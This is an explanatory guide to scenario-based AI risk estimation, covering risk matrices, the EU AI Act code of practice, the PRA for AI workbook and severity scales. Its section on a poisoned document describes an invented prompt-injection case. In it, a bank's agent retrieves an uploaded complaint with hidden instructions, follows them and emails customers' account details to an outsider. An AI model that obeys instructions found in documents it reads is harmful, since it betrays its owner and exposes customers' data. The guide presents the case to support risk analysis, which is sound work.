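# Scenario-based risk estimation for AI: rating severity and likelihood and combining them into a risk level

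## What a risk level is and how one is produced

Scenario-based risk estimation is a way to judge how dangerous a product or activity is, used mostly when too few accidents have happened to estimate the risk by counting them. An assessor (the person or team doing the rating) describes a way harm could occur, rates how severe the harm would be and how likely it is, and combines the two ratings into a risk level such as "medium". The US military has used this method since the 1980s. AI companies and their regulators have adopted it, along with most of its vocabulary.

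An invented case shows the whole procedure. A hospital group wants an AI system to draft replies to patients who write in about their medicines, and a nurse will approve each draft before it goes out. Tests have shown that the system now and then gets a dose wrong by a factor of ten. The assessor writes down one chain of events: a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a small child, the system drafts ten times the right amount, a tired nurse approves the draft, the parent follows it, and the child suffers permanent liver damage. On a three-step scale the assessor rates the harm "severe". For the first year of use the assessor rates its likelihood "possible". The hospital's table then gives the level:

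| | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | Medium | High | High |
| **Serious** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Minor** | Low | Low | Medium |

The risk level is "high", so the hospital adds a small program that compares every dose in a draft with a reference list and blocks the draft if any dose doesn't match. An overdose would injure a child just as badly as before, so the severity rating stays the same. But the assessor now rates the likelihood "unlikely", which lowers the risk level to "medium".

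The hazard here is the system's tendency to get doses wrong, which exists whether or not anyone gets hurt. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" in its entry *hazard* (2013). Writers on AI often prefer "risk source". Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) use that term in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* and say it means essentially what other standards mean by "hazard". They define harm as damage or loss to people, property or the environment, and they include bad social developments as well as single events.

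The risk scenario is the chain of events from the hazard to one specific harm, here from the wrong dose to the injured child. Severity is the size of the harm if the scenario happens. Likelihood is the chance that it happens within a stated period. Without the period, the word means very little, because something "unlikely" in one conversation may be close to certain over a million of them. The risk level is the category that the table, called a risk matrix, assigns to the pair of ratings.

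The hospital's final rating of "medium" describes its residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Standards Australia and Standards New Zealand's *Risk management* (2009) notes that residual risk can include risk that nobody has identified. The hospital's rating covers only one scenario, so the board can't use it to judge the risk from scenarios that the assessor failed to think of.

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the current US military standard, calls the harmful event a "mishap" and limits the term almost entirely to unintentional harm. This definition fits AI badly because much of the worry about AI concerns people who want to do damage. A likelihood rating for a scenario involving such people has to include a guess about what they will choose to do.

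### Three kinds of scale

Standards Australia's (2013) risk assessment handbook divides risk analysis into qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative types. These types use scales that permit different arithmetic, and assessors often do calculations that their scale doesn't support.

The hospital's scales are ordinal, meaning that their categories have an order but no defined distances between them. "Severe" is worse than "serious", for example, but by no defined amount. An assessor can compare two ratings on such a scale, pick the worst of a set, or find the middle one, but cannot meaningfully add, average or multiply them. People multiply anyway, by numbering the categories 1 to 3 and reporting that a severe and possible harm scores 3 × 2, or 6 out of 9. The resulting ranking can depend on which numbers they choose. With these numbers, a severe and unlikely harm scores 3 (3 × 1) and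 a serious and possible one scores 4 (2 × 2), so the second looks worse. Numbering the severity categories 1, 2 and 5 keeps them in the same order and is therefore just as valid on an ordinal scale, but the first harm now scores 5 while the second still scores 4.

A lookup table like the hospital's technically avoids this objection, because someone chose each cell's entry directly, without multiplying anything. That person still needed their own view of how much worse "severe" is than "serious". The US military standard of 2000 numbered all twenty cells of its example matrix from 1 (worst) to 20 (mildest). These numbers are only ranks, so cell 4 is worse than cell 8 but not necessarily twice as bad.

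On a semi-quantitative scale, each category stands for a numerical range. In the Department of Defense's standard, a "critical" mishap is, among other things, one that costs at least $1 million and less than $10 million. *System Safety*, a set of slides by McAllister and Turner on the standard's history, lists the probability ranges from the 2000 edition, in which "occasional" means between one in a thousand and one in a hundred for an individual item. An assessor can multiply the ends of these ranges to find that a critical and occasional mishap corresponds to an average loss of between $1,000 and $100,000 per item. This is informative, but it is a hundredfold spread within a single cell. The range for "remote" is much wider, from one in a million to one in a thousand, so a critical and remote mishap could correspond to an average loss of anything from $1 to $10,000 per item. The ranges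 for the two cells overlap, which is one source of error in risk matrices.

If every step on both scales is a factor of ten, the category numbers are logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. The common habit of multiplying the category numbers is therefore wrong on such a scale. BCS, the British professional body for computing, warns that adding fails unless both scales use the same step. It also argues that tenfold steps are too coarse for likelihood, since each square of the matrix then covers a range of 100 to 1.

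Fully numerical estimates permit all the ordinary arithmetic, provided that the harms share a unit. With them an assessor can calculate expected harm: list the possible outcomes, multiply the probability of each by the size of its harm, and add up the results. In symbols,

$$E = p_1h_1 + p_2h_2 + \dots + p_nh_n$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $h_i$ is its harm. Suppose that the hospital's system has a 90% chance of injuring nobody in its first year, a 9% chance of injuring one patient, and a 1% chance of injuring fifty because a faulty update goes unnoticed for a week. Expected harm is 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 50, or 0.59 injured patients. Most of that comes from the outcome with a 1% chance. The scenario with the tired nurse, which is the one that the assessor wrote down and rated, accounts for 0.09 of it.

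A risk level normally combines one severity rating with one likelihood rating, so when a scenario has several possible outcomes, someone has to decide which one to rate. The British Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* mentions this difficulty for fires, which can hurt no one or kill many people. Expected harm accounts for all the outcomes, but it is the same for a certainty of one injury in a year as for a one-in-a-million chance of a million injuries, and many sensible people would not treat these as equal.

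### Where the matrix came from

The first edition of the American military standard, in 1969, had categories for how bad a hazard was but no matrix. According to McAllister, of the US Air Force, and Turner, of the arms maker Raytheon, the 1977 edition added levels of probability, described in words. The 1984 edition combined the two lists in a matrix, in an appendix, and the 1993 edition added numerical ranges to the words. McAllister and Turner say that a committee picked those ranges. It had too few levels to go down in steps of ten, so it jumped from one in a thousand to one in a million, a figure that came from the munitions world and appealed because it seemed "unapproachable". In the 2012 edition, "improbable" still generally means less than one in a million.

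By then the matrix had moved out of the appendix. Under the 2012 edition, programmes have to use the standard's own tables unless they obtain formal approval for tailored ones. That edition was amended in September 2023, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence procurement.

A second line of standards began with the joint Australian and New Zealand standard on risk management, published in 1995 and revised in 1999 and 2004. Standards Australia and Standards New Zealand's *Risk management* (2004) is meant for any public, private or community enterprise in any industry, which helps explain why it spread so widely. In 2005 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) took the 2004 edition as the first draft of a world standard, ISO 31000, which it published in 2009. ISO 31000 redefined risk as "effect of uncertainty on objectives" but kept the process for managing it.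 A companion handbook, Standards Australia (2013), sets out the usual steps for qualitative work: defining scales for consequences, deciding how to express likelihood, then deriving the level from a table or matrix. Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the best-known criticism of such matrices, names the 1993 edition of the American standard and the 1999 edition of the Australian and New Zealand one as standards that spurred their adoption.

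Risk matrices came to AI from other fields. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques used in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and picked ten that might help companies trying to build AI as capable as people. They "strongly recommended" three of these: risk matrices, typologies of risk and a procedure for pooling expert forecasts. They also wrote that the techniques they reviewed would not be sufficient for catastrophic risks from AI. The Ministry of Defence similarly treats its own matrices as a broad-brush tool that should never be the only one used for complex or high-consequence issues. That caution applies to catastrophic risk from AI, which is both complex and high in consequence.

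### What European law requires

The procedure now has legal weight. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines risk as a "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity. Koessler and Schuett quote an almost identical definition that ISO and the IEC published in 2014. The word "combination" is broad enough to cover both multiplying two numbers and looking up a cell in a table.

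The Act also sorts AI applications into legal classes, which are also called risk levels. *Risk levels*, by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, lists spam filters and customer-service chatbots among the many uses that carry few or no obligations. Legal rules about the kind of application determine its class, so nobody has to rate a scenario to classify a particular spam filter.

For the most advanced general-purpose models, the detail is in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The chapter covers "systemic" risks, roughly those that arise from the most capable models and could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. Providers (the companies that put models on the market) can choose whether to sign the code. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,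 the attraction of signing is that regulators will presume a company that follows the code complies with the EU AI Act. The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them, including the power to recall a model, began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Three of the code's commitments cover the path from scenario to decision.

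Commitment 2 deals with identifying risks. Signatories must always consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

They must also use a structured process to search for other risks. For each risk they identify, they must then develop scenarios that are "appropriate", including in number and level of detail. There is no minimum number and no template.

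Under Commitment 3, which covers analysis, signatories gather background information, test the model, build on the scenarios to work out how the harm could come about, continue monitoring after release, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The code allows this estimate to take the form of a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or any other adequate format, in words, numbers or something in between. Its examples range from a single word such as "moderate", through a pair such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", to a percentage range alongside a range of damage in euros. However, signatories must use estimation methods that are at least state of the art, which the glossary places beyond best practice. Such methods seem unlikely to produce a bare "moderate" often, although the format requirements alone would allow it.

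Under Commitment 4, signatories decide whether the risks are acceptable. They define tiers for each risk in advance. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of the model's capabilities, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached. Signatories may also use the model's tendencies, risk estimates or other measures to define them. Where tiers don't suit a risk, signatories can use other criteria, except for the four risks that every signatory must consider. They have to leave a safety margin for abilities that the tests missed, for improvements after the assessment and for safeguards that people find ways around. They must judge both each risk and the overall systemic risk, but the commitment gives no rule for combining the individual risks. If they find the risks unacceptable, they may not proceed until they have restricted or withheld the model as necessary, added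 safeguards and repeated the assessment. CSET points out that the provider decides what level of risk is acceptable.

### Capability thresholds

A tier defined by capabilities is a capability threshold, not a risk level. The threshold describes what a model can do, such as give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The expected harm also depends on how many people would try, how many would get past the safeguards, how many would fail for reasons unrelated to AI, and how many people the successful ones would kill. Two models with identical test results have crossed the same threshold, but the likelihood of misuse differs if one is available only through a service that its developer monitors and anyone can download and alter the other.

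According to CSET's summary, providers compare their estimates of likelihood and severity with tiers based on capabilities. Taken literally, this compares two different kinds of quantity, but the code's glossary connects them by describing each tier as corresponding to a certain level of systemic risk. Commitment 4 leaves it to the provider to justify that the tiers keep the risk acceptable. The estimate from Commitment 3 must inform the decision but doesn't have to determine it. A company can therefore meet the requirement to estimate harm with a word or a cell in a matrix, then base its release decision mainly on what the model can do, as long as it can defend the link between the model's capabilities and the estimated harm.

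## Building a risk scenario

A scenario links what an AI model can do to an estimate of the harm it might cause. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model. They found that published scenarios for AI tend to cover one field each, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually don't trace the whole chain from hazard to harm.

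Touzet and colleagues use a definition that Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed in 1981, in which a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The scenario has to come first, because a likelihood has to be the likelihood of something. For an AI system, that something needs six details. Here is the hospital's overdose scenario with all six filled in:

| Detail | The hospital's scenario |
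|---|---|
| **System and version** | Version 3.2 of the drafting system, for patients' questions about medicines |
| **Actor or fault** | The system gets a dose wrong by a factor of ten; nobody intends harm |
| **Steps** | A parent asks about fever medicine, the system drafts ten times the right dose, a tired nurse approves it, the parent follows it |
| **Harm** | At least one child suffers permanent liver damage |
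| **Period** | The first twelve months of use |
| **Safeguards assumed** | A nurse reads every draft; no program checks the doses |

If any row is missing, two assessors can agree on all the facts and still give different ratings. One might assume the dose-checking program is running and the other that it isn't. The model version matters because a supplier can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and the new model may make different mistakes.

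When someone in the scenario intends harm, analysts call the exercise threat modelling. The steps are then harder to write because an attacker, unlike a tired nurse, can respond to a failed step by trying another way.

### The workbook

The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a research organisation, has turned scenario writing into a procedure. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and its spreadsheet workbook. Probabilistic risk assessment comes from nuclear power and spaceflight. For example, engineers trace the sequences of events that could damage a reactor core and estimate the probability of each. They can do this partly because a power plant has separate components with known failure rates. Nobody can yet divide a large neural network into such components, so the workbook relies much more on the assessor's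 judgement.

The assessment in PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* is meant to examine how a highly capable system could harm society, including through misuse, loss of control and side effects. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. The assessor rates each scenario using the workbook's tables, and the spreadsheet looks up the risk level.

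According to the project's website, PRA for AI, the workbook's first two releases, in October and November 2024, were alpha versions, and a detailed case study is planned. Wisakanto and colleagues report that experts from other high-risk fields reviewed the method and particularly liked how it breaks complex scenarios into steps. This is some evidence that the method is usable, but it doesn't show that the workbook helps assessors find more of the scenarios that matter.

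The assessor starts by filling in a form with the system's name, its exact version, the period covered, and assumptions about safeguards and setting. The assessor also enters how many versions the assessment covers, from a single build to a product line that includes future models. Covering a whole product line saves work, but the assessor must then rate models that don't exist yet.

The assessor then goes through the taxonomy of the system's "aspects", which fall into four categories. Capabilities are general abilities such as planning. Domain knowledge is expertise in dangerous fields such as biology or computer security. Affordances are the ways the system can act or people can reach it, such as tools and access rights. Impact domains are what could be harmed, from a person's privacy to an ecosystem. The published table has about sixty aspects in ten groups. The assessor asks how each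 one could lead to harm, and adds hazards relevant to the system because the workbook's examples aren't meant to be complete.

Going through the list of impact domains helps assessors notice harms they might otherwise overlook. A hospital that starts from the drafting system's known fault will think about doses, and may never ask what else the system could do with patients' messages. Working through the list would lead it to consider privacy as well. But Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may fix on the listed examples and miss stranger possibilities.

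In **bottleneck analysis**, the assessor imagines each aspect of the system in turn at the highest level it could plausibly reach, keeping everything else the same, to find the point where a new kind of harm becomes possible. For example, the hospital system's access to tools currently lets it only write drafts. If it could also send them, a wrong dose would reach the parent without going through a nurse first, even though the model would be no more likely to make the mistake.

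Changing one aspect at a time can't reveal harms that need two changes at once, so deeper versions of the assessment also examine pairs. Sixty aspects give nearly 1,800 pairs and more than 34,000 combinations of three, so Wisakanto and colleagues recommend examining combinations of three or more only where someone already knows of a threat or can think of one. Their example is a system with strong logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network. Such a system could plan sophisticated attacks that it couldn't plan if it lacked any one of the three.

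The assessor also looks for harms from competence, where the system succeeds at something people don't want, and harms from incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. The hospital's overdose is a harm from incompetence. So is an example in the workbook where a system with a flawed picture of cause and effect contributes to disastrous decisions at a nuclear power plant. In a workbook example of harm from competence, a system that combines knowledge from several fields discovers a new scam, which thieves use to steal about $20 million.

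Ordinary accuracy tests catch much incompetence. Dangerous competence is harder to test for, because a system can achieve a harmful goal in many ways that nobody listed beforehand. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms. Many of the worst cases probably involve both, as when a system plans well but acts without understanding the side effects.

### From a poisoned document to a leak

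After identifying a hazard, the assessor traces a path from it to a harm. Wisakanto and colleagues divide this path into six elements and illustrate them with a case from a 2025 Microsoft taxonomy of failures in AI agents. The system in this case looks up documents in a knowledge base and uses them to answer questions or carry out tasks.

| Element | What it is | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| **Source aspect** | The feature of the system where the path starts | The system can add outside documents to its knowledge base |
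| **Source hazard** | The danger that this feature creates | An attacker could supply a document containing misleading data or hidden instructions |
| **Intermediate steps** | The stages between source and harm | The system processes the document and stores it |
| **Propagation operator** | The way the problem spreads or changes between stages | During a routine query, the agent retrieves the document and acts on it |
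| **Terminal hazard** | The last event before the harm | The agent forwards sensitive data to someone with no right to it |
| **Terminal aspect** | The part of the world that suffers | Individuals' privacy and security, through a breach of confidentiality |

(The names for the two hazards are shortened here. Wisakanto and colleagues call them "aspect-adjacent hazards".)

The attack works because the system can follow complicated instructions and send data, but can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from those in a stranger's document.

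The path explains the mechanism well, but an assessor couldn't rate it yet. It doesn't say which system this is, how much data leaks, over what period, or what the owner has done to prevent it. A version with invented details that would be ready to rate might read:

> A bank releases version 2.1 of its customer-service agent. Within a year, an outsider uses the bank's website to upload a complaint containing hidden instructions. The agent stores the complaint, retrieves it while answering another customer, follows the instructions, and emails the account details of at least 1,000 customers to the outsider. The bank scans uploads for viruses but not for hidden instructions.

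The assessor can work along such a path in either direction. In forward chaining, the assessor starts from the feature of the system and asks what could happen next, often using an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever things could go differently. Starting from the bank's stored complaint, they might find other harms, such as the hidden instructions making the agent issue refunds or give customers false advice. In backward chaining, the assessor starts from the harm and asks what would have to be true for it to happen, often using a fault tree. Starting from the leaked accounts, they would find other causes, such as a dishonest employee or a stolen password. Backward chaining also shows that this leak depends on the agent being able to send email to outside addresses, so removing that ability would prevent it even if the agent still read poisoned documents.

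An assessor who uses only forward chaining tends to miss causes outside the system, and one who uses only backward chaining finds only harms that someone has already thought of. Neither method includes a rule for when to stop. Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors decide when they have examined enough scenarios, but require them to write down their reasons.

### Environment, threat source and capability

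Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, devised a much shorter scheme with three parts, which are the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. In the bank's case these would be an agent that reads outside documents and can send email, an outsider who wants account details, and the ability to carry out written instructions.

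Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the scheme to seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks, manipulation and models that copy themselves to other computers. The researchers use it to set "red lines", which are outcomes that nobody should accept, and "yellow lines", which are concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone and can go into routine use with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, its development or release should be suspended.

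The three parts are useful because a capability test leaves out two of them, the environment and the attacker. But an assessor would also have to add the harm and the period before rating severity or likelihood, because the same environment, attacker and capability would fit the leak of one customer's address or of a million customers' accounts, next week or in ten years.

In mid-2025, Shanghai AI Lab placed 18 models in risk zones. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers tested whether models could find errors in laboratory procedures and whether they knew hazardous facts. These tests measured capability but didn't show how it could lead to a weapon. The researchers wrote that they couldn't rule out the yellow zone for most models, and that saying more would require detailed threat modelling.

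### The reasonable worst case

The UK's National Risk Register covers dangers of every kind, from floods to terrorism, so its scenarios must be comparable across very different hazards. A company assessing one AI model can more easily avoid this problem. The register uses a "reasonable worst case" for each risk, which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of that risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Older official guidance, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), explains that officials can't compare risks consistently if one department describes a bad flood and another describes a mild cyberattack.

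Officials write the scenario before they rate it. For the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025), which uses a similar method, they draft the reasonable worst case, then assess its likelihood within five years and its effects on health. The national register also uses five years for accidents and natural hazards, but two years for malicious threats, because these can change faster. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* explains that likelihood is the chance that the reasonable worst case itself happens at least once in the period, not the chance of any flood or any cyberattack.

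The likelihood of a scenario depends on its wording, as the example of a future pandemic shows. The UK government rates the pandemic's impact as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5–25%. The guide says in one place that "up to 50%" of the population falls ill, and in another that 50% does. The chance that exactly half the population falls ill is close to zero, so the rating has to cover a range. "At least half" would include worse pandemics, while "up to half" would include milder ones, which are presumably more common. An assessor can avoid this ambiguity by writing "at least" before the amount of harm, as in the hospital and bank scenarios.

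Leaving out the extremes makes more sense when planning for emergencies, such as deciding how many vaccines or generators to buy, than when deciding whether to release an AI model. The outcomes that worry people most about advanced AI are extreme, and Wisakanto and colleagues point out that the expected harm from a global catastrophe can be large even if its probability is far below 1%. An assessor who discards such an outcome as unreasonable before rating it in effect gives it a probability of zero. The workbook does not exclude extreme outcomes. Its severity table goes up to global catastrophe, and its likelihood table goes down to odds of less than one in a trillion.

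### How much detail to include

Every condition added to a scenario either lowers its probability or leaves it the same. In symbols,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \le P(A)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ if $A$ happens. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone uploads a poisoned complaint to the bank within the year, a 50% chance that the agent then retrieves it and obeys, and a 40% chance that at least 1,000 accounts leave the bank as a result. Multiplying these gives 4%. Now suppose the assessor makes the outsider a former employee with a grudge, and that this is true of one such attacker in five. The probability falls to 0.8%, which is a whole level lower on the workbook's scale, where each likelihood level covers a factor of ten. The customers are no safer than before.

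But the story with the grudge sounds more believable, because it has a motive. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the resulting mistake the conjunction fallacy. In a 1982 experiment, they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its scenario was a special case of the first group's.

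Detail can therefore lead an assessor to overestimate or underestimate risk. An assessor who rates a detailed scenario intuitively may rate it too high. Multiplying correctly gives the right number for that scenario, but the assessor may then report it as the risk of the whole hazard, which is higher.

A sensible rule is to keep the steps that the harm can't happen without, and any details that change how severe it would be or which safeguards would work, even if this makes the scenario longer. The nurse's approval stays because no overdose from the hospital's system can happen without it. Including it doesn't change the true probability, and it reminds the assessor to consider how often tired nurses miss mistakes. The former employee's grudge can be cut because the leak could happen without it. The attacker's position as an outsider stays because it affects which safeguards would work, since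 an employee could put a document into the knowledge base without using the public website.

The guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published also warns about risk descriptions so specific that officials can't carry out parts of the assessment. Assessors are at least as often tempted to write a scenario that is too vague, such as "AI causes a data leak", which leaves them with nothing definite to rate. If several specific scenarios are worth keeping, the assessor has to combine them afterwards, which creates other difficulties.

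### Worst cases and typical cases

The UK government notes that most power cuts are short and local. A failure of the whole national grid is unlikely but would be catastrophic. A rating for "power cuts" could describe either, and the worst mistake is to mix them. Combining the severity of a national failure with the likelihood of a local cut would overstate the risk, since nobody has predicted frequent national failures. Combining the severity of a local cut with the likelihood of a national failure would understate it.

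The bank's agent has the same range. It might fairly often include one customer's address in a reply to another, and very rarely send out thousands of accounts. The British method rates only one case near the top of the range. Wisakanto and colleagues let the assessor attach several pairs of severity and likelihood to one scenario, which keeps more of the information. The worst case doesn't necessarily get the highest risk level. If the small leaks are frequent enough, they may do more harm in a year than the large one, and rating only a reasonable worst case would miss this.

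### Harm without an initiating event

The workbook's instructions call for an initiating event at the start of each scenario, but some harms don't begin at a particular moment. For example, doctors who rely on an AI system to read scans could gradually lose the ability to notice its mistakes, without any attack or component failure.

Wisakanto and colleagues use propagation operators to handle gradual harm. One of these, "accumulation", covers small harms that add up to a major one over time. A related operator, "accrual", covers sudden events that are unlikely in the short term but probable over a longer period, although they also use it in one example for small harms adding up. Sudden events and accumulating harms need different treatment. An ordinary scenario can handle a sudden event if it covers a longer period. For example, an event with a 0.1% chance each month has about an 11% chance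 of happening at least once in ten years. The doctors' loss of skill grows a little every month, rather than happening by chance in one of them.

The British government separates sudden events, which it calls "acute", from long, slow problems, which it calls "chronic", and assesses chronic risks by a different method. It lists the evolving impact of AI as chronic, alongside climate change, and requires officials to show how such problems could worsen acute events. This is reasonable for the doctors, but less so for AI as a whole. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the register's next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the 2025 edition referred to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A loss of control could develop slowly, but it could also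 happen within days, which would make it an acute event like a cyberattack.

An assessor can still write a gradual harm as a scenario by replacing the initiating event with a threshold, a date and a comparison. For the doctors, the scenario might be "By the end of 2031, doctors who have used version 4 of the system for five years miss at least 10% more tumours when working without it than similar doctors who never used it." This statement will turn out true or false, so the assessor can estimate its probability, and can rate its severity from the missed tumours. The comparison is needed because some doctors' skills would have declined anyway. The threshold is arbitrary, since a 9% increase would also harm patients, but the assessor can write two or three versions with different thresholds.

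The choice of period matters more for gradual harms than for sudden ones. The workbook gives one year and five years as examples. An assessor who looks only one year ahead might correctly find that the doctors' skill will hardly change. Assessors in later years could find the same if each took the doctors' skill at that time as the starting point. Each would rate the risk as low while the loss kept growing.

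## Rating how severe the harm would be

An assessor rates severity by comparing the harm in a scenario with a scale of levels. Whoever builds the scale has to choose which kinds of harm count, where each level starts and which examples illustrate it, and how to rate a scenario that involves several kinds of harm.

Which harms a scale covers depends on its purpose. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates incidents that have already happened, covers 13 kinds of harm, including psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children. It rates each incident separately, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. The workbook for probabilistic risk assessment has a row for job losses but none for injuries. Its lowest severity level starts at one death or $10 million in damage, so the hospital's overdose doesn't reach it, although the hospital reasonably calls the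 same harm "severe".

Severity levels can be defined by numbers or by descriptions. The Australian Government's *Risk consequence guidance table* uses descriptions, which suit harms that are hard to count. If an AI system makes a public service harder to use, a brief inconvenience that doesn't prevent anyone from using the service is "insignificant", while a limited and reversible problem that causes difficulty for some people is "minor". These descriptions are imprecise, since "some people" could mean ten or ten thousand.

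When a scenario causes several kinds of harm, the usual rule is to rate each kind separately and keep the highest level. Under the American military standard, for example, a mishap is "catastrophic" if it could cause either a death or a loss of $10 million. This rule can understate the total harm. On the workbook's scale, 15 deaths and $150 million in damage are each level 1, but at the workbook's usual rate of $10 million per death, they add up to the equivalent of 30 deaths, which is level 2. With two kinds of harm, though, the total is at most twice the larger one, which is a small error on a scale whose levels each cover a factor of 20 or more.

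Rating a scenario on the scale requires an estimate, which is often rough. If the bank's poisoned document exposes 1,000 customers who lose $5,000 each, the damage is $5 million, which is below level 1. With 100,000 customers, it is $500 million, which is level 2. Harms without precedent are harder to estimate, but people in other fields do it regularly. For years, the US government has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

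### The workbook's six levels

Here are the workbook's levels as Wisakanto and colleagues published them, with the dollars per death worked out from the two columns before it:

| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Dollars per death | An example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Marginal but non-trivial** | 1 | $10 million | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| **2. Tragic** | 20 | $200 million | $10 million | A plane crash |
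| **3. Severe** | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million | Hurricane Katrina |
| **4. Devastating** | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million | The Iraq War |
| **5. Extreme** | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million | The Second World War |
| **6. Globally catastrophic** | 500 million | $400 trillion | $800,000 | A third world war |

The death figures come from a formula. In the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and so on), each number is the sum of the two before it. The upper end of level $n$ is a product of these numbers, starting with the eighth:

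$$U_n = F_8 \times F_9 \times \dots \times F_{n+7}$$

Level 1 therefore ends at 21 deaths, level 2 at 21 × 34 = 714, and level 3 at 714 × 55 = 39,270. Multiplying by 89 and then by 144 gives about 3.5 million for the end of level 4 and 503 million for the end of level 5. After rounding, levels 2 to 6 start at these five numbers.

Each level is wider than the one below. Level 1 covers roughly a factor of 20 and level 5 a factor of more than 140, so an event that kills 4 million people gets the same rating as one that kills 400 million. Wisakanto and colleagues justify the growing steps on the grounds that harm from AI can cascade through society. The formula makes the boundaries look more principled than they are, because cascading harm is a reason for a wide scale but not for Fibonacci numbers in particular, and they chose the starting point to get practical boundaries. Multiplying by 50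 each time would give similar boundaries of 1, 50, 2,500, 125,000, 6.25 million and 312.5 million.

### Ten million dollars per death

After setting the death figures, Wisakanto and colleagues converted them into equivalent amounts of other harms. At levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, the rate is $10 million per death. American regulators use similar figures to decide how much is worth spending to prevent one expected death.

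Level 4 does not match the rate of $10 million per death, which would make it start at $400 billion. The published figure is $40 billion, most likely because a zero was left out. As published, level 4 starts at only about six times the damage of level 3, while level 5 starts at 875 times the damage of level 4. With $400 billion, the steps are 57 and 88, much like those for deaths. The table also lists Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, under level 3. That fits a level 4 threshold of $400 billion but not the published one.

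The figure for Level 6 is harder to explain as a mistake. At the usual rate, Level 6 would start at $5 quadrillion, which is several times all the wealth in the world, so no financial loss could reach it. Perhaps Wisakanto and colleagues lowered the figure to a loss that could happen, but there is no explanation in the table.

The row for job losses contains a plainer mistake. Levels 1 to 4 start at 300, 6,000, 200,000 and 12 million people out of work for a year or more, which is about 300 people for each death at the same level. At that ratio, level 5 would start at about a billion, but the published figure is 15,000, which is lower than the figures for levels 3 and 4. An assessor who followed it literally would give the closure of a few large factories the same severity rating as the Second World War.

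The project's website has no notice of a correction. PRA for AI lists the November 2024 release as current and the next, planned for June 2025, only as "expected", with no change to the severity table among its features. Until the table is corrected, assessors should probably start level 4 at $400 billion and say so in their report. Otherwise a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage and kills nobody will be rated one level too high.

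### Harm to rights and dignity

Suppose a city's AI system wrongly stops housing benefit for 2,000 tenants. They lose $3 million in total before anyone notices, and some of them lose their homes. The case still falls below the workbook's level 1, because nobody dies and the loss is well under $10 million.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) suits this case better. The Council is an intergovernmental human rights organisation, separate from the European Union, and HUDERIA is its non-binding method for assessing what an AI system could do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It builds severity from three variables:

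- **Scale**, which others call gravity, is how serious the harm is for the people it reaches. Assessors also consider who would suffer most from it. Losing a month's benefit is an annoyance for a tenant with savings and may mean eviction for one without.
- **Scope** is how many people the harm affects and for how long. It includes the proportion of a group that is exposed. In a city of a million, 2,000 people are few, but they might be a third of all the tenants who receive the benefit.
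- **Reversibility** is how far people can get back to their earlier situation, and with how much effort. The city can repay the money within weeks. It can't easily return a flat that somebody else has moved into.

The workbook's numerical rows capture only part of scope because they count deaths, dollars and jobs regardless of who is affected. HUDERIA, however, has no fixed rule for combining its variables into a level. The Council of Europe allows numbers, a matrix or a set of rules, and suggests considering both grave harms to a few people and slight harms to many. Two careful teams could therefore agree on every fact about the 2,000 tenants and still report different levels.

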